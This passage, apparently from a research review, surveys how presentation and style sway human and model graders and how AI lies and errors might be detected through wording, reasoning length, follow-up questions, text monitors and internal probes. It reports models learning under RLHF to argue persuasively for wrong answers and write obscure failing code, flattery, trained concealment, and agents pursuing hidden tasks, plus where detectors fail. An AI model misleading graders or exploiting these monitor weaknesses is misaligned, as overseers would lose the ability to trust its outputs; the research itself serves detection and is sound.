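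Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, a difference that could be chance. The models had more information than their explanations conveyed. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings reached an AUC of about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

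*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment suggesting that short explanations can cause problems too. In it, 24 professionals judged a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had inserted a wrong conclusion into seven of the answers and left the reasoning before it intact.

| Length of the answer | Wrong answers caught | 95% interval |
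|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% |

Medium-length answers may include enough reasoning for readers to notice that the conclusion doesn't follow, but not so much that the mistake is hard to find. But each question came with an answer of only one length, so each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, and the medium group may have contained the mistakes that were easiest to spot. Even the "long" answers had at most 150 words, so the result is weak evidence about the multi-page answers that models often give.

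### Can training make errors more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more persuasive. It compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

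| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. In the first row it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The columns on wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase there doesn't come from the trained model failing on harder questions.

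Before training, the models often argued badly for wrong answers, for example by defending one option at first and the other by the end. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The students had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

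In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training program had cut off the passages so early that the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the passages, so it couldn't reward correct answers as such, only arguments that sounded right. The study is widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but these flaws make that reading much harder to defend.

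Chandna and colleagues repeated the first experiment with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. The missing text therefore explains most of the original failure to improve.

They didn't repeat the human study, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short. It also limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

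The remaining result is that readers who had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers from a model after it had trained on a reward for plausible argument. It is unclear how often real training creates such a reward. Chandna and colleagues consider it a bug that the reward model lacked the source text, while Wen and colleagues defended this as realistic for human evaluation, since real graders also lack information. Both can be partly right, because no competent developer would deliberately hide the source text from a reward model, but on hard problems a grader may be unable to check the answer even with everything available.

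Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based directly on whether the output was correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the problem comes more from the choice of reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead, and think this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The best-known failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes this episode and cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that human evaluators tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Flattery involves an answer's content as well as its wording, but training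 on approval reinforces it in the same way.

### What model judges prefer when the content is the same

Model judges might be less swayed by presentation than people are, since they read every word and don't get tired. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Some pairs gave the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long.

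Each number below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the other. A judge with no preference would score 0.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
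| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, so the preference for length isn't universal. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the longer one in 88–100% of cases. They could recognise missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding.

The judges would be right to prefer markdown if it is easier to read, but four of them seem to favor it more than people do. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it for 73–97% of the same pairs. The human sample is too small to establish how much people like markdown.

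Reward models may favor different surface cues than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared their choices with people's on questions from Chatbot Arena. The discrepancy was over 50% for vague answers and for jargon-heavy answers, both of which reward models preferred much more than people did. It was only about 15% for structured answers. Developers who remove headings and lists from their training data might therefore leave the larger biases toward vagueness and jargon in place.

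### A plain right answer against a polished wrong one

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation can make a judge choose a wrong answer. They had a language model add a persuasive feature to the wrong answer and make the right one plainer. For example, the wrong answer might cite an invented MIT study while the right answer cited nothing. In the test of tone, the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant. Each test used 500 pairs of answers, and the table shows how often a judge picked the right one.

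| Judge | Invented citations | Confident tone | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 92% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 93% | 91% |

The paper doesn't report how the judges did on unaltered answers, so some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes. But the citation and tone tests drew on the same collection of questions. On the pairs with citations, Gemma's accuracy fell to chance and Opus failed on a fifth. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain Opus's failures, because it almost always picked the right answer in the tone test.

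*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which invented citations also fooled people. A person can at least look for the cited study, while these judges had only the text. Hou and colleagues found that language models without access to the sources still had some stronger preferences about citations than people did, though these varied with the model and the data.

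The judges' weak response to formatting in Yin and colleagues' study seems to conflict with Soumik's results, but the two studies used different judges and different tasks. Soumik's answers had the same content, so only presentation could decide between them, whereas one answer in each of Yin and colleagues' pairs was wrong. Formatting may therefore act mostly as a tie-breaker. It would then matter little when one answer contains a clear error, but a great deal when a developer is choosing among sixteen decent ones.

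A judge is more accurate when it is warned about the particular bias before it reads the answers. With invented citations, a warning raised Opus's accuracy from 79% to 91% and Gemma's from 51% to 75%. Asking Opus to review its own verdict afterwards raised its accuracy only to 84%. In a typical failure, Opus correctly identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

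These improvements may overstate how well a warning would work in practice. The polished answer was wrong in every pair, so a judge that always chose the plain one would have scored 100%. A judge that marked down every answer with citations would also do well on this test, but it would mark down good answers with real references too. A fair test would also include pairs in which the polished answer is right.

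### When models review research papers

Scientific reviewing is a harder case, because papers seldom have one verifiable answer. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, half of them accepted. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. Six other models then reviewed each version separately.

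| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

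"Accepted" means the review score was above 4.5 out of 10. Decisions by Gemma and Qwen almost never changed because both gave nearly every paper a high score. Gemini's decisions often changed in both directions, mostly because its scores varied a lot even when it reviewed the same text twice. For Sonnet, the imbalance is too large to be noise.

The results show a penalty for caution more clearly than a reward for confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal scientific writing. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions above the originals. When the researchers inserted hedges into confident papers, all three models tested gave lower scores. Removing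 words that stress certainty had a smaller effect.

Reviewers who can see the same experiments and numbers in both versions of a paper should mostly judge those. If authors learn that hedging lowers scores, they have a reason to hide uncertainty that readers need to know about. A reviewer could still defend giving the cautious version a lower score, because "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", and a paper that claims less has arguably contributed less. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep each claim's scope and evidence the same, and according to automated checks it largely preserved the content, though least well in the cautious versions.

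A model can agree with human reviewers and still have this bias. On the original papers, Sonnet's scores agreed with human scores slightly better than human reviewers agreed with each other (0.88 against 0.84), yet Sonnet favoured confident versions by the widest margin, about seven to one. A developer who checked only agreement with people would have considered Sonnet the best reviewer and missed the bias.

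The models showed no consistent preference between wording typical of native speakers and wording typical of second-language writers. Both versions were grammatical and fit to publish, so the result doesn't show how models treat papers with language errors.

### Machine-written reviews in actual use

Reviewers at ICLR have already used models to generate reviews, even though the conference forbids it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied about 9,000 papers submitted to the 2026 conference. Each paper had one review that the detector Pangram classed as human-written and one that it classed as machine-written. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that the models were given better papers to review.

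According to the paper's abstract, machine-written reviews scored one point higher on average than human ones. The detailed results give averages of 4.43 for machine-written reviews and 4.13 for human ones, a difference of 0.3 points. The smaller figure is the better one to use because the paper reports the averages behind it.

Human and machine-written reviews also discussed different things. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it, and 32% more likely to comment on the research's relevance. Machine-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would work at larger scale. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models give less weight than humans to clarity and significance. But they measured how often reviews mention these qualities, which may differ from how much the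 qualities affect the score. Confident wording can affect a model's score even if its review never mentions the writing. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, reviews of the confident versions were also more favourable about methods, theory and contribution.

These results also don't show that models are generally lenient reviewers. In the rewriting experiment, GPT-5.5 gave the confident versions an average of 3.6, while Qwen3 VL gave the same texts 8.0. The gap at ICLR depends on which models reviewers used and how they prompted them. People who hand their reviewing to a model may also be more generous than other reviewers, or less willing to defend a low score.

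### Correcting a ranking for style

Leaderboards can try to subtract the effect of style from their votes. Many start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI system a strength β and assumes that

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers:

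chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(x_A − x_B))

Here x is a measurable feature such as length, and γ is how much that feature seems to affect votes. A ranking can include several features, each with its own γ. The program estimates the systems' strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. It can separate them because answers by the same system vary in length. If a system tends to beat a given opponent when its answer is longer than usual for that matchup, γ is positive.

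Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a strength gap of 0.58 without style control. A's answers are typically 100 words longer, and γ is 0.3 per 100 words. The corrected gap is 0.58 − 0.30 = 0.28, so A would win an estimated 57% of votes if the answers were equally long. A is still ahead, but the correction removes slightly more than half of its lead in strength. Corrections like this can substantially reorder a leaderboard, and *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that this happened in an earlier analysis that controlled for length.

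If voters like long answers for their length, the corrected ranking is fairer, and a developer can no longer climb it by adding padding. But if voters reward only useful steps, long answers still win more often because useful steps take words, so γ is still positive. Style control then takes credit away from the system that gave more help. Both kinds of voter can produce the same votes, so no analysis of votes and word counts can distinguish them.

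The same problem affects citations. *Search Arena* found that supporting and irrelevant citations had almost equal effects, so correcting for the number of citations would remove the credit for both. Telling them apart required checking whether each source supported the claim, which goes beyond measuring style.

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods for removing the influence of length from reward models. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the models agree less often with people's choices overall. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the models' failure rate more than doubled.

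A correction also covers only the features someone thought to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers remove one bias from a reward, training pushes harder on the others. It identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely to grow when developers correct for length. Likewise, a leaderboard that controls for length and formatting could still reward an overconfident tone.

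### When good style is part of a good answer

Some of what graders reward as style is useful to the reader, because even an accurate answer isn't good if nobody can follow it. Someone repairing a bicycle, for example, needs the steps in order, and a list may serve them better than a paragraph with the same content.

Clear writing can also expose mistakes. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model before RLHF wrote an incorrect program that put the main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the error. After RLHF, the model's program was still incorrect, but it put everything into nested loops and passed all the evaluators' tests. A grader who rewarded readable code would have made this kind of failure less likely.

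Graders can even pay too little attention to style. When Hosking and colleagues checked answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in those written in complex language, but the crowdworkers' estimates of errors hardly changed with complexity. Complexity was weak evidence of accuracy in these answers, and the crowdworkers didn't use it.

A feature of an answer helps readers judge it only if it raises their trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. Length didn't do this in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but expressions of confidence did when they matched the model's internal probabilities. The researchers selected cases where the explanation sounded unsure when the model's probability was low and sure when it was high. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more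 accurate.

A developer could therefore reward clarity and correctness separately instead of using one overall score. Hosking and colleagues' results with misplaced answers suggest that a different person should give each score, because a grader who dislikes an answer tends to find more errors in it. The person scoring correctness still needs a way to check the facts, or confident wording will influence that score too.

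## Can wording reveal when an AI system is wrong or lying?

People who can't check an AI system's answer may hope that its wording will reveal an error, a fabricated detail or a lie. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened, and the right answer is 1937. The chatbot makes an error if it answers 1931 because it learned the wrong date. It fabricates a detail if it has learned nothing about the bridge and makes up a date, perhaps with an invented newspaper report to support it. It lies if it answers 1931 but treats 1937 as correct elsewhere.

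*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) uses "hallucination" for unintentional falsehoods, including errors and most fabricated details, and "lying" for falsehoods that a model knowingly produces to serve some other aim. Researchers can't look up what a model knows, so they usually infer it from the model's behaviour. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan et al., 2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is hard to define for a language model.

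On this definition, a model that says "I do not know the answer" is lying if it knows the answer and honest if it doesn't. The words are the same in both cases, so some lies cannot be detected from the text alone.

### Which theories of human lying could apply to a model?

Reality monitoring doesn't apply to language models, because even their honest accounts don't come from memories of events they experienced. Theories based on guilt or the fear of being caught also have little relevance, although a model could imitate a nervous liar if asked.

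The verifiability approach is more likely to work because it depends on the details in a text, not on how the writer feels. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared paragraphs that two models wrote on five topics in response to neutral requests and requests for misinformation. The misinformation contained about 0.9 to 1.7 vague phrases per paragraph, such as "many residents" and "in recent months", which name nobody a reader could ask. The neutral text contained none.

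This result also limits Schuster and colleagues' claim that a model's style stays the same regardless of the user's intent. Their 2019 models continued an article, whereas a current model responds to a request and may write differently because of it. But some of the difference may come from genre, because "many residents" is a normal phrase in local news. The result also gives no reason to expect vague wording when a model makes an unintentional error.

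Cognitive load theory could apply too, because a plausible wrong answer may take more work than a right one. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers can measure its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) asked three models 210 multiple-choice questions many times each, telling them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without regard for the truth.

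| Model | Reasoning for truths, compared with lies | Reasoning for truths, compared with answers given without regard for truth | Share of those careless answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% less | 9% less | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% less | 52% less | 76% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68% less | 75% less | 41% |

Qwen used about three times as much reasoning to lie as to tell the truth. Gemma's figures exclude the answers it gave without reasoning, which made up 28% of its answers as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar.

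The last column is evidence against treating longer reasoning as a sign of falsehood. When GPT-OSS answered without regard for the truth, it was right three-quarters of the time, yet it reasoned about as long as when it lied. The extra length may therefore come from working out how to follow an odd instruction. Some of the reasoning supports this explanation, since it includes questions about what a liar would do or whether the role was a test of the model's safety training. The multiple-choice format may also add length, because a model told to lie must still choose among three wrong answers after finding the right one.

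The models in this experiment lied only when instructed to, and Morales and colleagues compared only group averages. They cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen that found longer reasoning when four models misrepresented their own actions without being told to, so role-play may not fully explain the effect. But hard questions also lead to longer reasoning, so someone who sees 800 tokens of it would need to know how many the same model uses when it answers the same question honestly. One practical advantage of the measure is that some companies report the number of reasoning tokens even though they hide the reasoning itself.

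### Do hedges and stated confidence reveal errors?

A model's stated confidence could help readers judge whether its answer is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence rises strongly with their accuracy, especially in reasoning models. But overconfidence grew as the questions got harder, so stated confidence was least reliable on the hardest questions, where readers would most need it.

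Leading models differ a lot in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the task and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

A common way to score such statements is the Brier score:

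Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that always says 98% and is right 82% of the time scores 0.82 × 0.02² + 0.18 × 0.98², or 0.173. If it always said 82%, it would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.148, but a reader still couldn't tell from its confidence which answers were wrong. GPT-5.6-sol comes close to giving the same confidence every time, because it put almost all its answers between 90% and 100%.

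*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported suitably low confidence. For example, someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.19, while a model that is right 75% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.25. Two of the models, however, beat the human tester.

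In ordinary prose, a model expresses doubt with words like "probably" instead of percentages. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that additional training made a model's hedges better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is less certain how well this would work for an individual reader, because the study scored each hedge by the average confidence readers took from it, and their interpretations varied substantially. If one person takes "probably" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same hedge can't be calibrated for both.

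Hedges can help a reader find errors, but only in a model whose hedges someone has tested. They are less useful for detecting lies, because a lying model may be sure of the right answer and has no reason to express doubt about the wrong one. When Pacchiardi and colleagues questioned GPT-3.5 about its lies, it repeated them more than 80% of the time without being instructed to.

### Counting words in a model's answers

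Word counts can separate a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones quite well within a single dataset. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested classifiers on replies from four open-weight language models instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. The simplest classifier used only counts of the words and word pieces in each question and reply, and its AUC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's lies to 0.91 for Gemma's.

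*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for flattery. A classifier based on word frequencies identified replies that gave in to the user's view with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the model and the kind of question. *RogueAI* (2026) found a smaller difference between truthful and deceptive agents in an Italian dialogue game. Across 2,269 turns, the average length was a little over 70 words, and the two groups differed by about four. That gap is statistically significant with so many turns, but it would be of little help to a player judging a single turn.

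High scores can also come from a quirk of the dataset. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied one in which models say whether they know the answer to a hazardous question. Most of the lies are false denials by models that do know. These are the counts for Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Denies knowing | Other reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 125 | 14 | 139 |
| Honest answers | 135 | 1,865 | 2,000 |

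A program that flags every denial catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags only 7% of the honest answers, for an AUC of 0.916. But over half of the denials are honest, and the program can't distinguish them from the false ones. In 190 cases the reply was exactly "I do not know the answer", and 78 of those were lies while 112 were honest. Because these replies are identical, their wording can't help separate the lies from the honest answers, which means it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

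Goyal and colleagues also tested their classifiers on kinds of lies missing from the training data. The average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even for the versions that used the model's internal activity as well as its text. For one kind of lie, where a model under pressure picks a wrong answer to a harmful question, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to 0.5. Classifiers of human lies showed the same weakness on new topics. Each model had its own classifier, so the experiment can't show whether a classifier trained on one model would work on another.

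### Asking unrelated questions

In 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues instead looked at how a model behaves after a suspected lie. They prepared 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the lie's subject. Some were about lying in general, some were about facts, and some had no clear answer.

The detector asks each of 48 yes/no questions directly after the suspected lie, returning the conversation to that point each time so that one answer can't influence another. A simple classifier then turns the answers into a probability that the earlier statement was a lie. Because the detector needs to question the model, it doesn't work on a saved article or a press release.

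They trained the classifier only on lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. It still worked on other models, on models trained to lie, and on false sales claims that nobody had explicitly requested. Even nonsense questions helped, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The researchers didn't fully understand why the method generalised so well.

Later tests were less favourable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained the method for newer models and tested it on two kinds of lies. Some came from models whose prompts instructed or pressured them to lie. Others came from models the researchers had trained to hide something. One such model treated its user as a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

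The unrelated-questions method had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted lies but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly. The method's AUC also fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so a better cut-off would have recovered only a little of the lost accuracy. Training may not be the main cause, because the method also did badly when prompts alone made the models keep the secret about the user's gender. This suggests that it had learned to recognise only some kinds of lies.

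### Monitors that read text and probes that read internals

A probe is a small classifier that analyzes a language model's internal activity instead of its text. Companies are often reluctant to give access to that activity, so a probe's value depends on how much it adds to what a good monitor can learn from the text alone.

Estimates vary of how much access to a model's internals improves lie detection. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes, which read those internals, did only slightly better than detectors without access to them. In their own tests on familiar lies, reading the internal layer closest to the output raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors using that layer reached an AUC of 0.92 with 100 training examples, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 examples without any layers. Access to internals can therefore greatly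 reduce the amount of training data needed, at least for familiar lies.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes with strong text monitors on AI agents, some of which were instructed to pursue a hidden task the user hadn't asked for. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts. The text monitors were language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

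| Test | AUC of the best probe | AUC of the best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes slightly outperformed the text monitors and cost far less to run. The researchers left out some leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many requests, so a more capable text monitor might have matched the probes. Text monitors do well here because a hidden task usually requires visible actions.

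Probes can add much more when the text is uninformative. In another test, two differently trained models both denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The denials were structurally identical, so a text monitor would have had no basis for telling them apart. A probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. Since the lies and the honest denials came from different models, other differences in training could have contributed to this result. But probes also distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUC of up to 0.997.

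These results are much better than those Cooney and colleagues reported a few months earlier. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and another's from 0.81 to 0.65, on lies from models that Cooney's team had specially trained. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the same setting. They trained on far more varied data and used probes that combine many layers and words, so the earlier failure seems to have been partly a limit of simpler probes.

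### Internal measures can have the same confounds as style

A model's internal activity reflects both how a reply is worded and whether the model represents it as true. A probe, which is a classifier trained on that activity, can therefore learn style even though it does not take the text as input.

Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their lie scores detected the wording of denials rather than lying. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its internal activity over each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A reply's position along that direction is its lie score. One direction, built from characters who deny or admit knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies in the dataset of denials. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know.

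On the 190 identical replies from Llama, this direction and two similar ones scored an AUC of 0.71 to 0.72, while directions chosen at random reached 0.73. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even an arbitrary measure could partly separate them.

The researchers then built a direction for knowledge itself. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and gave the model the same denial as its reply to each, so that the reply's wording couldn't affect the result. This direction scored 0.79 on Llama's identical replies. It beat the random directions clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

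Other tests point to the same weakness. *Position* (2026) found that some earlier deception probes often raised false alarms on honest material that resembles deception, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translations of someone else's lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes work by Kumar in which changing only the style reduced probes' accuracy to chance, and training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. SheepDog used similar training to improve fake-news detectors.

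The prompt, like wording, can be a confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of eight earlier probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a character prompt, so the probes could have relied on the prompt to tell them apart. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character prompt.

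Three more tests separated truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the false answer was more likely in context than the true one. In another, the model played a character who privately believed the falsehood. In the third, giving the true answer meant disobeying an instruction, such as when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offered a choice between "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows AUCs for five of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

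| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
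| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Llama, each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Seven scored below 0.4 on obedience, so they treated an answer that broke a formatting rule as if it were false. One likely reason is that models are trained to be both honest and obedient, so the two go together in most data.

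The researchers also trained the new probe on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the three tests aren't surprising, because they designed its training to remove those confounds. Its score of 0.98 on the characters' answers is more informative. Other confounds probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

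### Which test cases are really lies?

Whether a probe failed can depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. Someone who doesn't consider acting a form of lying could say that a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working correctly.

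Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They are mainly interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be producing a trained response, without trying to influence what Alice believes.

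Role-play makes it harder to label a reply as a lie. In one standard test, a model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When the researchers asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often named AI safety or machine-learning researchers. It may have treated the exchange as fiction.

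A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen and was hard to correct. Correcting it was easier when the prompt had told it to pretend to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt without the instruction to pretend may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake.

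Detectors of AI lies, like detectors of human lies, are affected by doubtful labels of what counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector that finds no lie in such a model might be right. The researchers also found an error in how the cut-off for one well-known probe had been set. The probe's reported recall was at least 96% with 1% false alarms, but correcting the error reduced its recall to 73%.

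One solution is to read the model's reasoning and keep only cases where it states the truth before denying it, as Cooney and colleagues did for their own trained models. A language model that saw the reasoning when judging the replies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the highest of the detectors they tried. But the selection favoured that judge, because it removed lies that left no sign in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues warn of a related problem. If researchers labelled every reply without openly stated deception as honest, a detector that caught only openly stated deception would get a perfect score.

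## What can be checked instead of style?

Someone who wants to know when a bridge opened can look up the date instead of searching a chatbot's wording or internal activity for signs of an error. In Schuster and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the volunteer who could look things up did better than both the other volunteer and the trained detector. But looking things up takes time or money, and each kind of check tests something narrower than whether a text is reliable.

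### Comparing claims with outside evidence

An automated fact-checker usually searches for evidence, then has a language model decide whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on political and financial claims from the social network X. The labels came from Community Notes, corrections that volunteers write and other users rate. The table gives macro F1 for the three models that could search the web.

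| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

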